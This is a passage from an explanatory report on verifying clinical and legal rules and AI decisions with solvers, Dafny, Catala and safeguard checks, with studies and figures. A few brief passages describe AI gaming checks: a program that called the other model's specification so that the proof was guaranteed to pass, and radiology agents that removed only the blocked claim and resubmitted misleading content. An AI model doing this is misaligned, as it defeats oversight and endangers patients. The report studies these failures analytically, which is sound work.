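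Newer models may well do better. At this level of accuracy, a machine translation gives experts a useful first draft, but nobody should use it to block or approve treatment.

### Why a proof can succeed when the translation is wrong

If one translation is unreliable, a team might ask for two and have a computer prove that they agree. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets its written specification. One model translated a clinical trial's eligibility criteria into a specification, such as "age at least 18 and body mass index below 35". Another model wrote a program to decide who was eligible. Dafny then tried to prove that the program and the specification gave the same answer for every possible patient.

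In a preliminary version, both models received the same ready-made list of facts from the trial document. The proof succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. Maji recognised that this did not test the models' ability to read the criteria, because they had no opportunity to disagree.

In the main experiment, each model independently read the original text of 96 trial documents. The models shared variable names but not thresholds. The table leaves out documents for which one of the models produced nothing comparable.

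| Model writing the specification | Model writing the program | Agreed | Contradicted each other | One missed a criterion | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 91 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 83 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% | 91 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% | 96 |

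When the same model wrote both the specification and the program, the two agreed on 59.3% of documents. With the newest pair of models, they agreed on only 34.4%. Maji had no answer key, so these figures don't measure error rates. They also probably exaggerate the problem. The prompt for the specification asked for a strictly literal reading, while the prompt for the program asked the model to infer what the trial's authors intended, so the prompts themselves caused some disagreement. The models also had only one attempt, with no chance to correct it, and were older or smaller than the best models available in late 2026.

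Agreement between translations fell quickly as the number of numerical conditions grew. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, it was 79% for documents with one to three conditions, 53% for four to seven and 15% for eight or more. The first two figures are close to what would result if the translations agreed on each condition 89% of the time (0.89² is 0.79 and 0.89⁵ is 0.56). The third is lower than that rate would give, but it comes from only 13 documents. Almost any long guideline will contain a disagreement, so teams should compare translations rule by rule.

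A successful proof didn't show that either model had interpreted the trial document correctly, because Dafny compares the program only with the specification, not with the document. In one case, the model writing the program found no numerical limits in the document, so its program called the other model's specification and returned the answer, which guaranteed that the two would agree. In another case, the proof succeeded for a specification that no patient could satisfy. The proof will also succeed if both models independently make the same mistake.

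Comparing translations is still a good way to decide where experts should look first. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites work outside law that achieved 99% soundness by cross-checking several machine translations of the same text. Soundness here means, roughly, that what the system accepts as valid is valid. But people have to deal with everything the cross-check rejects.

### Lawyers and programmers writing together

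Catala, a programming language for legislation, relies on people to translate the law into code. For their paper *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) interviewed lawyers and programmers at a French administration about how they turn statutes into software. The lawyers write a detailed explanation of the law, and the programmers code from the explanation, often without returning to the law itself. When the explanation is ambiguous, the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers.

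With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together. They put each passage of the law into a file, and the programmer writes the code for it directly underneath. The lawyer checks that the code matches the passage.

Statutes usually give a general rule followed by exceptions, and Catala has the same structure. In simplified notation, a definition looks like this:

⟨exception₁, …, exceptionₙ | condition : value⟩

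If exactly one exception applies, the program uses that exception's value. If none applies and the general rule's condition is true, the program uses the general rule's value. If two exceptions apply at once and the law doesn't rank them, the program stops with an error. Stopping is sensible for high-stakes decisions, because silently picking one exception would settle a legal question that the law leaves open.

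Merigoux and colleagues wrote the whole calculation of French family benefits in Catala, covering 27 articles of the social security code. The file has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Its results matched the official online simulator, but the simulator didn't cover children in the custody of social services. They therefore read the code of OpenFisca, the open-source project behind the simulator, and found that it lacked a rule exempting families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap on the benefit. OpenFisca's developers corrected the code.

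The work is slow. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15% of one notoriously difficult section of the US tax code. At that pace, the whole section would take around 50 hours, although Merigoux and colleagues expect the rest to be easier. They also spent a person-month proving that a key step in translating Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning. That proof supports the claim that the software does what the Catala file specifies, but the lawyer is still responsible for making sure the file matches the law.

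Language models can draft Catala too. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote code for French tax law and 88.8% of it was syntactically valid, which means only that a computer can read it.

Use in government is at an early stage. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026), the Catala team has carried out two proofs of concept, with France's family benefits agency and its tax authority. Catala's own introductory book urges caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits. The method could suit clinical guidelines, which also have general rules and exceptions. However, they contain many more terms like "fit enough for surgery" that pair programming cannot make exact.

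### Finding contradictions and gaps

Once the rules are written in logic, a solver can look for defects that a reader would probably miss. Hall and Eiers built VERIMED to do this and tested it on the dialysis machine's 64 requirements. Most have the form p → q, such as "if the infused volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm must sound". Let C be the background facts, such as that flow rates can't be negative, and let M be C together with all the requirements. VERIMED runs four audits.

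| Question | Formula for the solver | Sign of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Can all the requirements hold together? | M | No solution |
| Can this rule ever apply? | C ∧ p | No solution |
| Is it possible to break this rule? | C ∧ p ∧ ¬q | No solution |
| Do the other rules already guarantee it? | (M without this rule) ∧ p ∧ ¬q | No solution |

The requirements were consistent, and each one could apply and could be broken. Two were redundant. One of them concerned venous pressure falling below its lower limit, which could never happen if the machine met another requirement, that the pressure stay well above that limit. But a real pump may fail to meet that requirement, and an engineer who deleted the "redundant" rule might remove the protection against that failure. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review a rule, not as sufficient reason to delete it.

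VERIMED also uses repeated translation to expose ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement several times, with enough randomness for different readings to appear, and a solver checked whether the versions were equivalent. This flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. In one example, a temperature range of 33 to 40°C could include or exclude its endpoints, and the solver returned 33°C and 40°C as the cases to settle. The model then rewrote all 12 requirements until each one's translations agreed.

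Having a model rewrite an ambiguous sentence is risky because the rewrite keeps only one reading, and the later agreement between translations hides that others were possible. VERIMED shows the user the final wording, but asking the user about 33°C before any rewriting would be better. Agreement between several translations from one model also can't rule out ambiguity, since the model may produce the same reading every time.

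In a further test, Hall and Eiers planted 256 faults based on reports of real incidents with dialysis machines. VERIMED detected 249 of them by comparing each altered requirement with the original formal model. This is good evidence that the translation preserves small changes in wording, which would help a team compare two editions of a guideline. It is weaker evidence that VERIMED would find faults in a new guideline, because there is no correct version to compare it with.

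Solver feedback also helped a language model apply the rules. Hall and Eiers wrote 65 questions about what the machine had to do in a given state. Without feedback, 55.4% of the model's answers followed from the formal requirements. This rose to 80.0% when the feedback listed the requirements the model had violated, and to 98.5% when it also included a counterexample. The answers were scored against the formal requirements, so an answer based on a mistranslated rule would have counted as right.

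None of the four audits finds a missing rule. If every patient should receive some answer, a team can ask the solver for a patient to whom no rule applies:

¬(c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ),

where each c is the condition of one rule. This would expose an age group that a guideline forgot. It wouldn't expose the vomiting patient at the metformin clinic, because vomiting isn't in the vocabulary.

### When two guidelines conflict

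Patients with several diseases fall under several guidelines, often written by committees that never met with each other. After correcting the translation errors, Xie and Du used a solver to compare the rules from their twelve guidelines in pairs. They classified each conflict by how the two rules' conditions overlap.

In 37 pairs, the rules covered exactly the same patients. For example, one rule continued SGLT2 inhibitors for people on dialysis or with an eGFR below 15, and another stopped them. Someone has to decide which guideline to follow.

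In 115 pairs, one rule covered a subset of the other's patients. For example, one rule forbids metformin below an eGFR of 30, and another advises avoiding it below 45. A clinic can satisfy both by never prescribing it below 45, so the rules differ in strictness more than they contradict each other. But the difference directly affects the metformin clinic, because a patient with an eGFR of 38 passes only the first rule.

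The remaining 2,442 pairs overlapped only for patients who met the conditions of both rules. For example, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for people with diabetes and kidney disease, while another forbids it for people with symptoms of low blood pressure. Clinicians would settle many such pairs immediately, since a contraindication normally outweighs a recommendation. Once the team writes that priority into the rules, the solver can stop reporting those pairs. The solver may also report combinations of conditions that are logically possible but never occur in a real patient.

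Xie and Du compared their automatic system with language models working alone on 226 pairs of rules, 97 of which conflicted. The system found 90% of the conflicts and GPT-5 found 19%. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the system scored 0.861 and GPT-5 scored 0.298. The comparison favours the system, because Xie and Du drew the test pairs from its own output before experts corrected them. A conflict that the system had overlooked completely might never have entered the test. Still, the gap is so large that a solver is probably worth using to find conflicts between rules, at least with models of GPT-5's generation.

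### Generating test cases

Tests give experts concrete cases to judge. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that generates tests for laws written in Catala. It uses concolic execution, which means running the program on one case, recording the branches it took, and using a solver to find a case that would take a different branch. The tool produced hundreds of thousands of distinct cases from real French and US laws in under seven hours of computing time.

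No lawyer will work out the right answer to hundreds of thousands of cases. Some faults can be found without knowing the right answer, such as when two exceptions conflict and the program stops. To find the rest, the team should select the few dozen cases that matter most for experts to answer. At the metformin clinic, those would include eGFR values of 29, 30 and 31, a patient with no eGFR on record, and the patient with liver disease on whom the two readings differed.

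Software can also use test cases to repair the rules. *Law And Order* (2026) describes a loop for tax forms that runs generated rules on cases with known answers, corrects the rules and tries again. In June 2026, AWS announced a similar process for its commercial checking service in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*. Customers write tests in ordinary language, and the system finds changes that would make the policy pass them. A separate workflow rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations.

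These loops save a lot of work, but they judge the rules largely by the tests, when the standard should be the guideline. A rule can pass every test and still be wrong for patients the tests don't cover. Experts should write the expected answers before they see the program's, and the team should keep some cases out of the repair process. Any rule or definition that the software changes needs to be approved again.

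### How experts can approve logic they cannot read

AI now writes very long computer-checked proofs, including a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The hypothesis fits in a sentence, and mathematicians agreed on its statement long ago, but a clinical specification may have fifty rules, and its readers may disagree about several of them. As proofs become easier to produce, human effort moves to checking the statement being proved. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends the same division of labour: "LLMs translate, formal systems verify, humans adjudicate."

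Most of the people best qualified to adjudicate can't read formal logic. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) addresses a similar problem for the policies that control who can open which files in cloud storage. Its tool, PolicySummarizer, computes an exact description of everything a policy allows. A language model then simplifies the description, and the tool measures how closely the simplified version matches the exact one. If the match falls below a threshold that the user sets, the tool shows the exact version instead.

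Forty-one software engineers and graduate students reviewed policies with and without PolicySummarizer. In the hardest task, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same access, and had to say which access the change had removed. Sixteen of the 41 (39%) correctly answered "none" when they read the raw policies, compared with 38 (93%) when they used PolicySummarizer.

All participants saw the raw policies first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that about 28 or 29 people would have answered correctly with practice alone. The tool also nearly supplied the answer, since it is designed to report what a change allows or removes. That is a fair way to help a reviewer, but the result doesn't show that people would notice when an accurately summarised policy is bad. The participants also didn't review any medical rules.

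Asking a language model what a policy does is a poor substitute for describing the policy exactly. Vatsa and colleagues had reasoning models predict whether a policy would allow particular requests, half of which were meant to be allowed and half denied. Guessing would score about 50%, and the models scored only 59% to 68%, even though they explained the policies fluently and consistently.

Gupta and colleagues gave their clinicians the NICE recommendation, the formal rule and a restricted-English version of the rule side by side. Catala can produce a similar document, and OCaml's *package catala* describes a PDF that lets lawyers review and certify the code. Reviewers can still miss errors when reading such a document. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students a passage of US tax law with its Catala code, in which they had planted a reversed comparison sign (≥ instead of ≤). After a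 short introduction and a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but only two of those seven had spotted the error.

Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging because the students had never programmed and were French lawyers reading American law. But five of the seven were ready to certify code with a serious mistake, which is worrying for anyone planning to rely on a lawyer's signature. A concrete case would probably have helped them notice the mistake, because a reversed sign gives absurd results for ordinary people.

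A clinic could therefore have its experts review each rule in restricted English next to the source sentence, and then judge test patients without seeing the program's answer. It could also plant errors in the rules to estimate how many real ones the reviewers miss. Suppose the clinic plants ten errors and the reviewers find eight of them, along with twelve real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 12 / 0.8 = 15 real errors, and about three are still in the rules.

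Experts should approve the content of a rule as well as its formal translation, since software can execute an unlawful rule perfectly. Each expert should also know which questions their approval covers. A kidney specialist can approve the threshold of 30, but a pharmacist or records manager may know more about whether a blank field should block a renewal, because that depends on how the clinic keeps its records.

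### Recording the version

The signature applies to one exact set of files. The record should contain the rules, the edition and paragraph of the source for each one, the vocabulary, the test cases with their expected answers, and the approvers' names. It should also include the ambiguous sentences and the readings the experts chose. Otherwise, someone who comes across the question about liver disease again in two years may settle it the other way.

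*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends borrowing version control and test suites from software engineering. Version control records who made each change and when, and lets anyone retrieve an earlier version. This helps with old cases as well as with updates after release. A 2015 reform reduced French family benefits for wealthy households, so an official recalculating a 2014 claim needs the rules as they stood then. Each rule should include the dates when it was in force, and the program should choose the version by the date of the claim rather than the date of the check.

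## Checking each automated decision against the rules

Once the clinic's experts have approved a version of the rules, a program can check every renewal against them before the renewal takes effect. The simple check of the metformin proposal looked only for a broken rule. A stronger check requires a proof that the rules allow the decision. The solver looks for this proof by assuming that the rules don't allow the decision and testing whether that assumption is consistent with the facts.

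### Proving a claim by denying it

The procedure has four steps:

1. Turn the record into facts, such as "eGFR = 82".
2. Add the approved rules.
3. Add the negation of the claim. If the claim is "this renewal is allowed", add "this renewal is not allowed".
4. Ask the solver whether all these statements can be true together.

The solver checks whether the facts and rules can all be true while the claim is false. If they can't, the solver has proved the claim. Logicians say that the facts and rules then entail the claim. If they can, there is no proof, and the solver returns an example in which the claim is false.

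The clinic's one-line specification, "renew → eGFR ≥ 30", needs a change before this works. It forbids some renewals but never allows one, so no fact about a patient could prove that a renewal is allowed. The clinic has to add the other direction:

allowed ↔ eGFR ≥ 30

For the patient with a recorded eGFR of 82, the solver receives three statements:

eGFR = 82
allowed ↔ eGFR ≥ 30
¬allowed

The first two make "allowed" true and the last makes it false, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the rule allows the renewal. If the recorded value is 28, the rule makes "allowed" false, nothing conflicts, and the solver returns "satisfiable". Without a proof, the program blocks the renewal.

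The double arrow means that kidney function is the only thing that matters, so the rule ignores the patient's vomiting. Anyone who approves a rule of this form also agrees to ignore every other factor.

"Satisfiable" can mean either that the claim is false or that the record lacks the information to settle it. If the record contains no eGFR, for example, the solver can make "not allowed" true with a value of 20 and "allowed" true with a value of 50. The program therefore has to run the check again with the claim in place of its negation.

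The second run becomes more useful as rules accumulate. The FDA also tells prescribers to stop metformin at or before a scan with iodine-based contrast dye if the patient has a history of heart failure. With that rule added, the specification becomes

allowed ↔ eGFR ≥ 30 ∧ ¬(contrast scan ∧ heart failure)

and the two runs together give these results:

| Facts in the record | Can "not allowed" be true? | Can "allowed" be true? | Result |
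|---|---|---|---|
| eGFR 82, no scan planned | No | Yes | Allowed |
| eGFR 28, no scan planned | Yes | No | Not allowed |
| No eGFR, no scan planned | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| No eGFR, heart failure, contrast scan today | Yes | No | Not allowed |
| Two current eGFRs, 82 and 28, no scan planned | No | No | The record contradicts itself |

Unlike an ordinary line of code, a solver can decide the heart failure patient's case without the missing eGFR. Every possible value leads to the same answer, so nobody has to wait for a blood test before stopping the drug. For the patient with two eGFRs, a program that ran only the first check would find that "not allowed" is impossible and report a misleading proof, because contradictory facts entail anything.

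### Checking a report against its own findings

The metformin facts are in fixed fields, but a lot of medical information is in prose, so a language model has to extract the facts. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) does this for chest X-ray reports drafted by AI models. Each report has a "Findings" section, which describes what is visible, and an "Impression" section, which gives the diagnoses. The verifier checks whether the diagnoses follow from the findings.

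A language model reads the findings and marks each item on a fixed list as present or absent. Anything the report omits or mentions too vaguely counts as absent. The rules set out which findings are enough for each diagnosis. For example, if the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs looks blunted, the patient has a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). GPT-5.2 drafted the rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians audited and refined them.

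For each diagnosis, Z3 searches for a case in which the findings and rules hold but the diagnosis is false. If the report states the diagnosis, the verdict is "supported" when no such case exists and "unsupported" when one does. If the report leaves the diagnosis out, the verdict is "missed" when the findings prove it and "correctly excluded" when they don't. "Correctly excluded" overstates the result, because the patient may still have a disease that the findings don't prove.

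Singh and colleagues tested seven models on five collections of chest X-rays. On average, the findings of MedGemma-27B, a medical model, supported 78.5% of the diagnoses it gave, and it gave 71.1% of the diagnoses that its findings proved. Qwen3-VL-8B's findings supported 94.4% of its diagnoses, but it gave only 42.8% of the diagnoses that its findings proved. For LLaVA-Vicuna-7B, the figures were 47.5% and 20.0%.

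A hospital could calculate these figures on its own scans without paying a radiologist to provide the right answers, so it could use them to compare models cheaply. But the figures measure only whether a report is internally consistent, so a model that wrongly reports fluid-like shadows on a healthy lung and then diagnoses an effusion would score very well.

Two of the collections, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, have labels for the diseases in each image. Singh and colleagues used them to test whether deleting the unsupported diagnoses makes reports more accurate. For MedGemma-27B on CheXpert, what they call soundness rose from 93.0% to 96.0%, while recall, the share of labelled diseases that the report mentions, fell by 6.0 percentage points.

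That looks like a reasonable trade until one works out what the percentages measure. Singh and colleagues define soundness as the share of stated diagnoses that the findings support. After a filter has deleted every unsupported diagnosis, that share should be 100%. The published numbers fit a different definition, in which every image counts as one decision for each possible disease:

1 − (false diagnoses ÷ all decisions)

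On that reading, false diagnoses fell from 7.0% to 4.0% of all decisions. Correct diagnoses fell from about 3.0% to 1.7%, as calculated from the other published figures. The filter removed a little over two fifths of the false diagnoses and about the same share of the correct ones, which is hardly better than deleting diagnoses at random. Precision, the share of stated diagnoses that are correct, rose by only 0.24 points, while recall fell from about 14% to about 8%.

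The same model did much better on NIH-CXR14, where the filter removed over half of the false diagnoses and about a tenth of the correct ones, and precision rose by 18 points. Singh and colleagues prepared a separate set of rules for each collection, so the quality of the rules may explain part of the difference.

They consider the loss of recall clinically beneficial overall, because fewer false diagnoses mean fewer unnecessary scans and procedures. The CheXpert result makes this hard to accept. Highlighting an unsupported diagnosis for the radiologist would be safer than deleting it.

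The guarantee holds only if the findings are true of the image, the language model has translated them into logic correctly, and the rules are right. Experts checked 100 of the translations and found no errors, though a true error rate of up to about 3% would be compatible with that result. Singh and colleagues leave the radiologist to check the findings. This is sensible, but it gives the radiologist most of the work, because checking the findings means reading the X-ray.

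### What 99% soundness means

The commercial service from AWS has a harder translation problem because it checks whatever a chatbot writes. An, Bayless and colleagues describe the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Three language models separately translate a question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the variables in the customer's policy. By default, the service reports the text as ambiguous unless all three translations agree in meaning.

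A solver then tests the conclusion. The service returns "Valid" if the policy and the premises prove the conclusion, "Invalid" if they refute it, and "Satisfiable" if they do neither. It returns "Impossible" if the premises contradict the policy. The metformin table uses the same four outcomes. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists three more for text that is ambiguous, too complex, or not expressible in the policy's variables.

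The solver is good at complicated rules. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a park charges $50 for admission and has a low-season price, a discount for people over 65, a processing fee, a tax and credits that visitors can buy below face value. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this isn't enough in the low season. The ordinary senior price is $35.75, so the answer looks right, and both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 accepted it. But the solver found that a senior who spends $9 on credits worth $15 loses part of the discount and still pays only about $35.34 in total, so the service returned "Satisfiable". Current models might well find this option too.

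In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the company advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A customer might take this to mean that the service recognises 99 of every 100 correct answers. The announcement doesn't define accuracy, but the figure above 99% in the research paper is soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all answers checked)

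An and colleagues checked 563 test answers three times each, for a total of 1,689 checks. The service wrongly approved 10, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. Soundness depends only on wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. This service confirmed the answer in only 169 (14.9%) of the 1,131 checks of correct answers.

An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a request ends in a wrong approval. A clinician looking at an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which was 10 out of 179, or about one in 18.

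The same test included language models that simply read the policy document and judged the answer:

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| AWS service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, three votes must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% |
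| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 55.0% |

Approvals from the formal check were only slightly more reliable than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Claude approved more than three times as many correct answers. This suggests that much of the service's high soundness comes from approving so few answers.

But this was a hard test for the service, because nobody had corrected the machine-written policies. In a smaller study, a person spent several hours correcting the policy for an airline's refund rules. The share of correct answers that the service confirmed rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The corrected policy produced only 20 approvals, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be above 10%. About two thirds of the tests were also available during the corrections. Even so,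 the improvement suggests that expert review of the rules matters more than the choice of solver.

A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mostly because of the language models. Singh and colleagues report that Z3 answers their queries in milliseconds. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) compared running times on ten cases. Compared with a plain prompt, adding logical verification raised the average from 1.5 to 4.6 seconds with one language model and from 4.9 to 78 seconds with another. The metformin clinic can avoid this delay by taking the eGFR directly from its database field.

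When the service doesn't approve an answer, the chatbot can rewrite it using the solver's explanation. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of "Valid" answers from 9% to 46%. Most of this gain came from "Satisfiable" answers, whose truth depended on something that neither the question nor the answer mentioned. On the test set described above, ten rounds raised the share only from 10.5% to 23.6%. Each new version is also another chance for a false pass. A clinic that lets its AI system revise a blocked proposal should make sure the system can't also change the facts about the patient.

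According to AWS, the service returns findings but doesn't block anything itself, so the customer's own software has to act on them. A team could therefore connect the service correctly and still send out every answer marked "Invalid".

### Rules that check sources but not their content

Many hospital safeguards involve no proof. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary rule checks in a simulation at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Six AI agents (models that can use software and change records) recorded whether someone had communicated a finding, prepared notes for a meeting about a cancer patient, and updated the status of follow-up scans.

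The researchers wrote 48 scenarios with invented patients. For 43 of them, they made a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 episodes.

At the lowest level, the system checked only basics such as access rights and whether the patient existed. The middle level added 11 fixed rules. They required, for example, that a cited document exist, be current and belong to the right patient and examination. The highest level added an AI checker, which read the sources and judged whether they supported what the agent was about to write. The table gives the share of episodes with at least one serious error, averaged across the agents.

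| Protection | All episodes | Consistent records | Misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| With 11 fixed rules | 16.7% | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| With rules and AI checker | 13.2% | 8.3% | 17.4% |

The fixed rules reduced serious errors by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase). They may have had no effect overall, although the result for consistent records alone suggests a small benefit. The rules and the AI checker together reduced errors by 6.2 points (interval 3.0 to 9.5). The choice of agent mattered more, since with permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made serious errors in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%.

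The rules did prevent some dangerous entries. In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected blood clot in the lungs, and nobody had told the referring doctor. The record also contained an X-ray report from the day before, with a note that someone had phoned in its findings. GLM-5.3 tried to add the X-ray finding to the CT summary as "communicated", which could have suggested that the doctor already knew about the CT result. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to another examination. The agent removed the entry and asked for someone to tell the doctor about the clot.

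The rules failed against misleading documents because a false statement can have a valid source. If an agent copies the wrong side from a transfer letter, the letter may still be genuine, current and about the right patient, and none of the 11 rules checks what a document means. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant episodes, whether or not they went on to make a serious error, and cited it in 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in those episodes, so they had not simply overlooked the evidence.

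A formal proof that the 11 rules were correctly programmed would not have changed this. A solver could help if each fact were stored with its source, as in "letter: left" and "hospital report: right". Given a rule that the two must agree, it would find the contradiction. But a language model would first have to extract the side from both texts, and someone would have to decide which kinds of disagreement matter. The AI checker already looked for contradictions between documents, and serious errors still occurred in 17.4% of episodes with a misleading document. Replacing the checker with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not further reduce serious errors for the two agents the researchers tested.

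Most blocks were unnecessary. With the fixed rules alone, 125 of 196 blocked actions (64%) would have caused no error. With the AI checker added, 404 of 595 (68%) would have caused none. Under the fixed rules, 63 of the 125 unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a task's status for which the designers had not defined a check. Unnecessary blocks didn't noticeably reduce the number of tasks that the agents completed correctly, because the agents could revise a blocked action twice. If a clinic sent each block to a person instead, about two thirds of the actions that staff reviewed would be fine.

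A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes that had a justified block (24%). Sometimes the agent deleted only the claim that had triggered the rule and resubmitted the misleading content.

All the records were synthetic German texts, so the error rates don't carry over to real wards. The researchers also scored the episodes automatically, and no independent radiologists checked the scores. The comparison between levels of protection is more trustworthy than the percentages, because every agent faced the same scenarios at each level.

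### Four ways a machine check goes wrong

When a check gives a bad result, the team needs to know what to repair. Most failures belong to one of four types.

| Failure | Example at the metformin clinic | Usual result | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction error | Someone typed 82 instead of 28 | False pass or false flag | Correcting the fact and rerunning the check changes the result |
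| Missing rule | The patient has been vomiting | False pass | The facts are right and the rules are sound, but no rule covers what mattered |
| Wrong rule | The program blocks every patient with an eGFR below 45 | False pass or false flag | Experts keep disagreeing with the same rule |
| Undecided case | The record has no eGFR | No answer | The claim and its negation are both possible |

Extraction errors are hard to notice in a single case, because a proof based on a wrong fact looks the same as one based on a right fact. Disagreement between separate translations of the same text is one warning sign. AWS gives the example of an employee who writes "2 years" when the policy counts months. If the variable's description reads only "How long the employee has worked", the translation may never convert this to 24. AWS advises customers who are sure of their rules to look for mistakes in the translation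 first, which is good advice if experts have reviewed the rules.

A missing rule leaves even less trace, because nothing causes the program to flag the case. One remedy is to list the parts of the record that the check did not use. In AWS's example of the fake doctor's note, the service will probably list the note among the statements it couldn't translate. The clinic could do the same with "vomiting since Tuesday" in a nurse's note. But most of what nurses write has nothing to do with metformin, so a person who reads the whole list every time will soon stop reading it carefully.

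A rule that is too strict leads to repeated overrides. When a patient's eGFR falls to between 30 and 45, the FDA asks prescribers to weigh benefits and risks, not to stop the drug automatically. If the clinic's program blocked everyone below 45, pharmacists would keep overriding it for patients whose eGFR is between 30 and 45. A rule that is too lenient is more dangerous because it produces no flags for anyone to complain about. The clinic would have to find it by examining decisions that passed.

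In *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification*, Çifçi, Karataş and colleagues (2026) show how a poor rule can cause a check to flag a correct decision. They used Z3 to audit a neural network that sorts single MRI images into three types of brain tumour and "no tumour". One rule required any image classified as a glioma to have uneven brightness, defined as a variance above 0.1 in the suspicious region. The network correctly identified one glioma with a variance of 0.098, but the check flagged it.

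On images from the researchers' own hospital, the network was wrong 2.58% of the time. The check flagged 1.24% of all predictions, but most of those were correct. Only 0.13% of all predictions were errors that it flagged, so it caught about one error in 20. On images from elsewhere, it caught about one in ten. A separately written program agreed with Z3 on every image, so the software was applying the rules correctly, but the rules were poor substitutes for a radiologist's knowledge. The rule for pituitary tumours, for example, assumed that every image was a horizontal slice, although the outside collection also included vertical ones.

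Checking decisions against the rules makes contradictions between the rules easier to find. In the airline study, "Impossible" results consistently led An and colleagues to conflicting rules. For example, one rule denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another granted a refund to passengers whom the airline had refused to let on board. The machine translation had missed that the second rule was an exception to the first.

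Undecided cases should be the easiest to handle, because the solver identifies them and the program can escalate them. But a program can also hide them. Singh and colleagues' verifier, for example, treats a finding as absent if the report doesn't mention it. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a more transparent system, VERDICT, which matches patients to clinical trials. VERDICT labels each entry criterion as satisfied, violated or deferred. Where the record and the system's policies leave a condition open, the solver assigns it a value, and the system lists that value as an assumption. For an ineligible patient, it also finds the facts and assumptions that would reverse the decision at the lowest cost.

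Letting a solver fill in missing values suits the search for trial candidates, because staff can check the assumptions before anyone enrols. It would be unsafe for renewing metformin automatically, because the solver could set a missing eGFR to 50 and the patient would then receive the drug based on a made-up blood test result.

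## Setting up human review that catches errors

When the metformin check blocks a renewal or can't decide one, the clinic can send it to a pharmacist. The clinic may also want a pharmacist to look at some of the renewals that passed, because the check passed both the mistyped 82 and the vomiting patient. In both cases, the pharmacist starts from a machine's answer and has to decide whether to believe it. People do this badly in some settings and well in others, so the clinic has to consider how the review works as well as whether to have one.

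### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

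This comparison is strict because the winner is chosen after the results are in, which favours whichever side had some luck. The true shortfall is therefore probably a little smaller.

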